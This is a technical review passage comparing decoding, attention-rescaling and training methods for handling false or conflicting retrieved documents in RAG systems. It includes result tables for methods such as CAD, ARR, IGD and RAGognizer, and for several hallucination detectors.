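Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested CAD separately in each of the table's four cells except the one where both sources are wrong. To find out which facts each model had already learned, they tested it on every question in three wordings without a document. They kept only the questions it answered correctly in all three wordings or incorrectly in all three, then supplied a correct or false document.

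They also proposed Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), which chooses a side at every token. If the model's top choice has a higher probability with the document than without it, ARR pushes towards the document, as CAD does. Otherwise it moves back towards memory. The size of the change depends on how much the two predictions differ. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers:

| Model | Method | Only document right | Only memory right | Both right |
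|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No change | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| | CAD | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| | ARR | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Mistral-7B | No change | 91.3 | 5.3 | 82.8 |
| | CAD | 70.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| | ARR | 88.0 | 22.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No change | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| | CAD | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| | ARR | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | No change | 86.5 | 1.8 | 93.8 |
| | CAD | 66.0 | 0.5 | 72.5 |
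| | ARR | 84.3 | 17.0 | 93.8 |

The unmodified models almost always failed when the document was false, so CAD had little room to do worse there. But it also did worse in the other two cells, including the one it was designed for.

Much of the damage was to the form of the answer. Llama-3-8B kept writing after giving the right name, Qwen2.5-7B cut "Greenland shark" to "Greenland", and Mistral-7B produced strings of underscores and scraps of web pages. CAD's formula can cause this because it applies to every token, including the one that ends the answer. Suppose the model has written "Sudan", and its probability of stopping there is 0.5 with the document and 0.8 without it. CAD then raises the probability of continuing from 0.5 to 0.8.

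CAD raised scores on NQ-Swap in tests by Li and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, so its value seems to depend heavily on the model and the prompt. Multiplying a head's output by five could cause the same kind of damage, so it makes sense to check the form of rescaled answers as well as their content.

ARR did much better with false documents, but still failed in at least two thirds of those cases. Three of the four models lost 2 to 4 points when only the document was right, although the paper says the improvement came without loss elsewhere. On ordinary Google questions with correct passages, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 60.4% to 48.4%.

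ARR's rule also measures the model's confidence rather than whether its answer is true. In the Kazakhstan example, the model is more confident without the document (0.8) than with it (0.6), so ARR lowers the probability of "Astana" from 60% to about 55%.

Jiang and colleagues also tried fixed strengths τ, with the final prediction proportional to $p_{\text{mem}}^{1-\tau}\,p_{\text{doc}}^{\tau}$. Ordinary RAG has τ = 1, and CAD with α = 1 has τ = 2. At τ = 0.75, which shifts the prediction slightly towards memory, Llama-3-8B scored about 71%, 18% and 82% in the three cells, better than ordinary RAG in all of them. Some of this gain probably comes from cleaner, shorter answers, because memory can't supply the right answer in the cell where only the document has it. In that cell, the same setting cut Mistral-7B's score from 91% to 66%.

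### Letting the user's request decide

Few tests of component-level methods give the model a false document and count the true answer as correct. ParamMute's test used false documents but counted answers as correct when they repeated the false claim. JuICE can help a model resist a false document, but someone has to choose in advance whether to favor the document or the model's own knowledge.

Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, take the direction from the user's request. Their Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD) adjusts output probabilities, not components:

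$$q(y)\propto p_{\text{user}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{doc}}(y)}{p_{\text{mem}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The first term is the prediction from the user's own prompt. Of the other two, one comes from a prompt telling the model to follow a relevant snippet of the document, and the other comes from three prompts telling it to answer without the document. A positive λ shifts the prediction towards the document, and a negative λ shifts it towards the model's memory.

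IGD starts with a 90% chance of trusting the document if the user asks for answers strictly from it, and 30% if the user asks for the truth. It then adjusts for the confidence of each prediction, and barely intervenes if the predictions agree. Before these steps, a filter can return the memorised answer if the answers without the document are consistent and the model strongly prefers them.

These are average accuracies when the prompt warned that the document might be misleading and asked for the correct answer. Each average covers three sets of 500 questions:

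| Model | Correct documents, ordinary RAG | Correct documents, IGD | False documents, ordinary RAG | False documents, IGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7 | 82.3 | 17.3 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.2 | 81.4 | 30.0 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.7 | 79.7 | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.9 | 69.1 | 13.4 | 42.6 |
| Phi-4 | 81.3 | 77.3 | 32.5 | 56.9 |

Ordinary RAG used the same warning, so telling these models to be sceptical was not enough to protect them. IGD scored 2 to 5 points lower with correct documents and 23 to 48 points higher with false ones. At those rates, its gains outweigh its losses once about 5% to 15% of documents are false, depending on the model. The real break-even point may be higher, because the false documents mostly concerned facts that the models already knew. Without any document, the models answered 60% to 82% of those questions correctly.

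When the retrieved documents were false, IGD reduced the share of answers repeating the false claim from 57.9% to 22.5%. Refusals and other wrong answers together rose from 16.3% to 19.2%, so IGD did not simply replace false answers with refusals.

Raising the limit on λ or lowering the starting trust in the document generally improved accuracy when the document was false and reduced it when the document was correct. Using one memory prompt instead of three had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-14B, cutting its accuracy on false documents from 74% to 55% and raising it on correct ones from 81% to 86%.

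### Incomplete and distracting documents

Documents can also be incomplete. Yeh and colleagues randomly removed up to 30% of the sentences from RAGTruth documents before running LUMINA, which compares predictions made with the retrieved document and with a random one. They also added up to 30% of the retrieved document's sentences to the random one. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a detector finds hallucinations without raising false alarms, fell by more than 0.1 for Llama-2-13B. It stayed stable for the other three models, and rose for Llama-3-8B when sentences were missing.

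This is encouraging for detection, but RAGTruth's answers come from models that had the full documents. The test therefore doesn't show how models write when the documents are incomplete, or whether rescaling would help in that case.

In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, adding passages that resembled the question but didn't help answer it cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's answers from 71% to 59%. AARF could make this effect worse.

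*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) tests almost the opposite change. Llama-3-8B answered questions that require several facts, using a mix of useful and distracting documents. When it answered wrongly, its early layers linked the question more to answer words in the documents and less to the rest of the question than when it answered correctly. The intervention therefore halves attention to the documents in early layers and multiplies attention within the question by 1.5. In later layers, it multiplies attention between the question and the model's own words by the same factor.

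Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers out of 667. In one example, the models had to name a singer's role in a film. The unmodified model gave the singer's name, while the modified model gave the role. The unmodified model had failed to finish the reasoning, rather than letting memory override the document.

The test seems to use the same 667 questions that the researchers analysed to design the intervention, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. They also don't report the effect of each change separately or compare their changes with random ones of the same size. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more attention to documents is always better.

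### How well settings transfer

Attention heads chosen using one kind of fact may not work for another. Li and colleagues chose heads using questions about capitals, then tested whether Llama-2-7B could still answer questions on other subjects correctly when given a persuasive false paragraph. PH3 reached 84% on official languages but only 12% on company headquarters, while JuICE reached 94% and 74% on the same subjects.

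PH3 also needs enough examples to select attention heads well. Using 200 examples almost doubled the share of Llama-2-7B's NQ-Swap answers that followed the document, while using four raised it only from 24.5% to 25.3%.

Training the model to attend more to conflicting statements also helps only up to a point. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, accuracy was highest when the attention goal made up 10% to 30% of the training objective. Above 30%, attention to those statements kept rising towards about 0.5 while accuracy fell. The model also has to attend to the question and the rest of the document.

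The internal signals may be weaker for other kinds of documents. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied models given facts as short triples such as "Einstein, played instrument, violin". One score measured attention to the facts linking the question to its answer, and another measured how closely the model's internal vectors matched the relevant facts. Together, the two scores detected hallucinations with an AUC of only 0.66 for Llama-2-7B and 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B.

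Adding simple features of the text, such as length, repetition and the number of commas, raised these to 0.83 and 0.85. The study doesn't report how well those text features perform alone, and they might do nearly as well. A more basic obstacle to practical use is that both scores rely on facts selected using the correct answer, which a live system wouldn't have.

### Training a model to detect its own hallucinations

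Ridder and colleagues changed the model through training instead of intervening during generation. Their method, RAGognizer, attaches a small classifier to the middle layer and trains it together with small added weight matrices in the model. The classifier estimates the probability that each token is hallucinated. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_t \ln P(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\lambda\sum_t \text{BCE}(\hat p_t,y_t)$$

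The first term trains the model to predict the answer's tokens. The second, binary cross-entropy, penalises the classifier for mistakes. If a token is hallucinated and the classifier gives a 0.2 probability that it is, the penalty is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, while at 0.9 it is 0.11. Because the second term also changes the model's added weights, it pushes the model to represent supported and unsupported tokens differently.

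The test set, from RAGognize, is half questions that the supplied text can answer and half questions that it can't. All figures are percentages:

| Measure | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 57.0 | 13.3 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Hallucinated, answerable questions only | 43.0 | 15.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Refusals (ideally 50) | 23.0 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
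| Well-formed answers | 99.9 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

For Llama-2-7B, this is a far larger reduction than AARF's trial suggests, with little loss of language quality. Some of the reduction comes from learning to refuse unanswerable questions, but hallucinations on answerable ones also fell by almost two thirds. The newer Qwen3-4B rarely hallucinated to begin with, so it improved by only two points. Results on Llama-2 may therefore greatly overstate how much such methods would help current models.

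Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers reduced Llama-2-7B's hallucination rate only to 43.8%, and made the model refuse two thirds of all questions. This suggests that the detection loss matters, but the two versions may not have been trained on the same text. RAGognizer's loss applies to hallucination-labeled answers from several models, some better than Llama-2-7B. Training on those answers with the detection loss switched off would be a fairer control.

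The training and test questions also came from the same automatic process. Ridder and colleagues say they did not monitor performance on unrelated benchmarks, so RAGognizer could have side effects like the loss of maths ability seen with ParamMute and IRCAN.

### Comparing the alternatives

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* compares instructions, contrastive decoding and training on the same questions. Its own method, ProbeRAG, trains the model to attend to conflicting statements. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, where "correct" means following the document even if it is false:

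| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: FaithEval | Llama-3.1-8B: ConFiQA | Llama-3.1-8B: SQuAD | Qwen3-8B: FaithEval | Qwen3-8B: ConFiQA | Qwen3-8B: SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 53.1 | 49.0 | 46.0 | 23.8 | 64.2 | 44.9 |
| Instruction | 15.1 | 67.4 | 47.7 | 13.9 | 69.2 | 46.1 |
| CAD | 42.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 28.7 | 62.0 | 44.5 |
| AdaCAD | 47.7 | 48.1 | 51.2 | 58.2 | 68.3 | 67.4 |
| CANOE (training only) | 56.3 | 77.7 | 49.7 | 60.2 | 86.5 | 53.4 |
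| ParamMute | 56.2 | 73.2 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 83.7 | 52.1 |
| ProbeRAG | 64.4 | 91.7 | 53.3 | 61.6 | 94.3 | 55.7 |

CANOE, which uses training alone, did slightly better than ParamMute in all six columns. ParamMute is the only method here that switches components off. The trained methods look best on ConFiQA, but their training data included other questions from that dataset. On the other two datasets, ParamMute improved Llama-3.1-8B by only about 3 points. AdaCAD, which adjusts CAD's strength at each token and needs no training, was the best method for Qwen3-8B on SQuAD.

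ProbeRAG's results also depend on steps other than its attention component. GPT-4o first splits the document into separate statements, and a filter removes the irrelevant ones. Without the attention component, the method still scored 86.4% on ConFiQA with Llama-3.1-8B.

Instructions are easy to add to a prompt but unreliable. On FaithEval, an instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 53.1% to 15.1%. In Li and colleagues' tests on NQ-Swap, an instruction raised Llama-3-8B's score by 15 points, nearly as much as JuICE did. Telling the same model to rely on memory raised its accuracy from 11% to 70% when the prompt contained one false sentence, but only from 0.4% to 3.7% when it contained a persuasive false paragraph. Rescaling had a much clearer advantage with the false paragraph, where JuICE reached 84.7%.

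A system can also leave the answer alone and have a detector check it. Ridder and colleagues compared RAGognizer with several others, using Qwen3-4B to read answers that other models had written. These are AUCs for whole answers, with an asterisk where a detector had trained on the same dataset:

| Detector | Uses internal signals | RAGTruth questions | RAGognize | HaluEval | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
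| RAGognizer | Yes | 0.874 | 0.949* | 0.904 | 0.727 |
| HallucinationProbes | Yes | 0.781 | 0.833 | 0.949 | 0.763 |
| MiniCheck-7B | No | 0.631 | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.717 |
| HDM-2 | No | 0.880* | 0.754 | 0.839 | 0.696* |
| LettuceDetect | No | 0.919* | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.609 |

RAGognizer has the highest average, but its lead comes almost entirely from its own dataset. On the other three datasets, it averages 0.835 and HallucinationProbes, which also trains a classifier together with added weights, averages 0.831. LettuceDetect's drop outside RAGTruth shows that a good result on one dataset is little guarantee of good results on others.

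The text-only detectors do surprisingly well when the document contradicts the model's memory, the situation that motivated much of the work on internal signals. On a separate set of questions with this conflict, MiniCheck had an AUC of 0.954 and RAGognizer 0.938, so comparing the answer with the document seems to be enough in these cases.

Prompting a model to act as a judge gives mixed results. In Yeh and colleagues' tests on RAGTruth, RefChecker's AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.64, compared with 0.74 to 0.86 for LUMINA. Stronger judges do better, as GPT-5 did on Tan and colleagues' financial questions.

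### Cost and access

Rescaling a fixed set of heads or layers adds almost no computation, but methods that first decide whether to intervene add more. CAD needs predictions from two prompts at every step. *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts* (2024) gives CAD's computing time as twice that of ordinary decoding, and three times for a related method that adds an irrelevant passage. IGD needs predictions from five prompts. RAGognizer adds only 3.7 million parameters and scores tokens as the model writes, but it needs training for each model.

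Access to the model is a bigger restriction, because rescaling needs open weights. CAD, ARR and IGD need only token probabilities, but Jiang and colleagues note that ARR can't use services that return only text. Instructions, separate judges, proxies and text-only detectors work with any model.

The papers on PH3, AARF, IRCAN, SpARE, JuICE and ParamMute all appeared before 2026, so none tests a large model released this year. None reports a trial in a deployed product either. Newer papers also use older models. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* rescales attention in Llama-3-8B, released in 2024, and SPARK's reported results come from two models in the Qwen3 family, released in 2025.
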